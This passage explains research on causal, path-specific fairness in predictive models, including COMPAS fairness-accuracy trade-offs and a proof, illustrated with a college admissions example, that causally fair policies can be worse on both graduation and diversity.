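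Removing the indirect effect adds more error because the mediator also distinguishes between people in the same group, and this model can avoid the effect only by ignoring M. Using M − A instead, which measures how a person compares with others in her own group, also closes the gap and adds only 1 to the error instead of 2. Chiappa's corrected variables and path removal in FACTS use this idea. But the program then needs each person's group as an input, and it gives a lower prediction to someone in group 1 than to someone in group 0 with the same M. An auditor would find a direct part of −1 and an indirect part of +1. If direct effects count as disparate treatment, this more accurate way of removing an indirect effect may be illegal.

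On the COMPAS data, Plečko and Bareinboim measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Removing the indirect effect of race lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points and narrowed the gap by 5. Removing the spurious effect, which runs through age and sex, lowered accuracy by about 6 points and narrowed the gap by 3. They conclude that removing the spurious effect narrows the gap most relative to the accuracy lost, but the ratios of gap reduction to accuracy loss are close, at 0.50 for the spurious effect and 0.42 for the indirect effect when calculated from these rounded figures. Removing the direct effect barely lowered accuracy. By their definition, a path whose removal does not lower accuracy at all gets a ratio of zero, the same as a path whose removal does not narrow the gap, so the ratio can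 rank the best path to remove as the worst.

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension from a causal viewpoint. They explain that studies finding negligible trade-offs in practice often use criteria such as equal error rates, which a perfect predictor would satisfy. But if race affects an outcome, it also affects a perfect prediction of that outcome along at least one path.

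How much the lost accuracy matters depends on what the model is predicting. In the census experiment, where removing the indirect effect reduced accuracy the most, the model predicts the salaries people actually received, and its imagined purpose is to set salaries for new government staff. If employers underpaid women, some of the accuracy is lost because the model no longer reproduces that underpayment. Lost accuracy is a clearer concern when a hospital uses a model to predict deaths.

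### Policies that are worse on every stated goal

Nilforoshan and colleagues study the drawbacks of path-specific fairness beyond lost accuracy, using the example of a college with a limited number of places. They consider people who all want more of the college's students to graduate, but who differ in how much they value admitting applicants from an underrepresented group. They prove that, for almost every population (the exceptions depend on exact numerical coincidences), any admissions policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is worse in everyone's eyes than some other policy with the same number of places. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, each causally fair policy had an alternative that produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

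One version of the constraint forces the college to give every applicant the same chance of admission, as in a lottery. It requires that applicants with any given combination of group and test score have the same average chance as they would have had in the other group. Suppose high scorers in group 1 have the highest chance. In group 0, some of them would have scored high and others low, so their chance must equal an average of the chances of group 0's high and low scorers. That average can equal the highest chance only if both high and low scorers in group 0 have that chance. The same argument applied to group 0 shows that low scorers in group 1 must have it too. If the college also considered age, and race had no effect on age, it could select by age but still not by test score.

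To see the harm, suppose each group has 100 applicants and the college has 100 places. High scorers graduate 80% of the time and low scorers 40%.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 30 | 60 |
| Low scorers | 70 | 40 |
| Admitted by lottery | 50 | 50 |
| Admitted by the alternative | 30 high, 25 low | 45 high |

The lottery produces 58 graduates on average. The alternative produces 70 and also admits five more applicants from group 0.

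This is a serious problem for people who support path constraints because they expect them to help a disadvantaged group, but less so for people who think an unfair procedure is wrong whatever its results. Tang and colleagues take the second view. They follow Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, in which there is no independent test of a just result, and a result is just because a fair procedure produced it. The theorem compares policies only by graduation and diversity, so it does not cover the preferences of someone who objects to how the college selects students. Some people would call the alternative in the example unfair, even though it improves both totals, because it rejects 15 high scorers from group 1 and admits 25 low scorers from group 0.

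The better policies may also be illegal. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that the efficient policies set a threshold for each group, and that these thresholds generally differ. Since the 2023 Supreme Court decision, a US university that set a lower threshold for one race would break the law. If the law rules out such policies, the theorem does not show that a causally fair policy is worse than the best lawful one. The lottery in the example would still be a bad choice for a college that wants graduates, since admitting all 90 high scorers and 10 low scorers would produce 76 graduates. However, that policy would admit fewer applicants from group 0.

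The lottery result also depends on race affecting different applicants' scores by different amounts. If being in group 0 lowered every score by exactly 50 points, the college could satisfy the constraint by setting group 0's threshold 50 points lower. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare. The lottery result does not cover looser constraints, such as Nabi and Shpitser's limit on an average effect. Nilforoshan and colleagues still expect policies that satisfy such constraints to typically be worse than some alternative policy. Their main theorem, as stated, applies to constraints that must hold separately for at least two kinds of applicant, so it does not directly cover a limit on a single overall average.

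Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for equalized odds, a non-causal rule that requires equal error rates across groups, so replacing path constraints with that rule would not avoid the loss. A college could avoid it by measuring the paths' effects without forcing any to zero, and then choosing among lawful policies by their expected effects on graduation and on each group.
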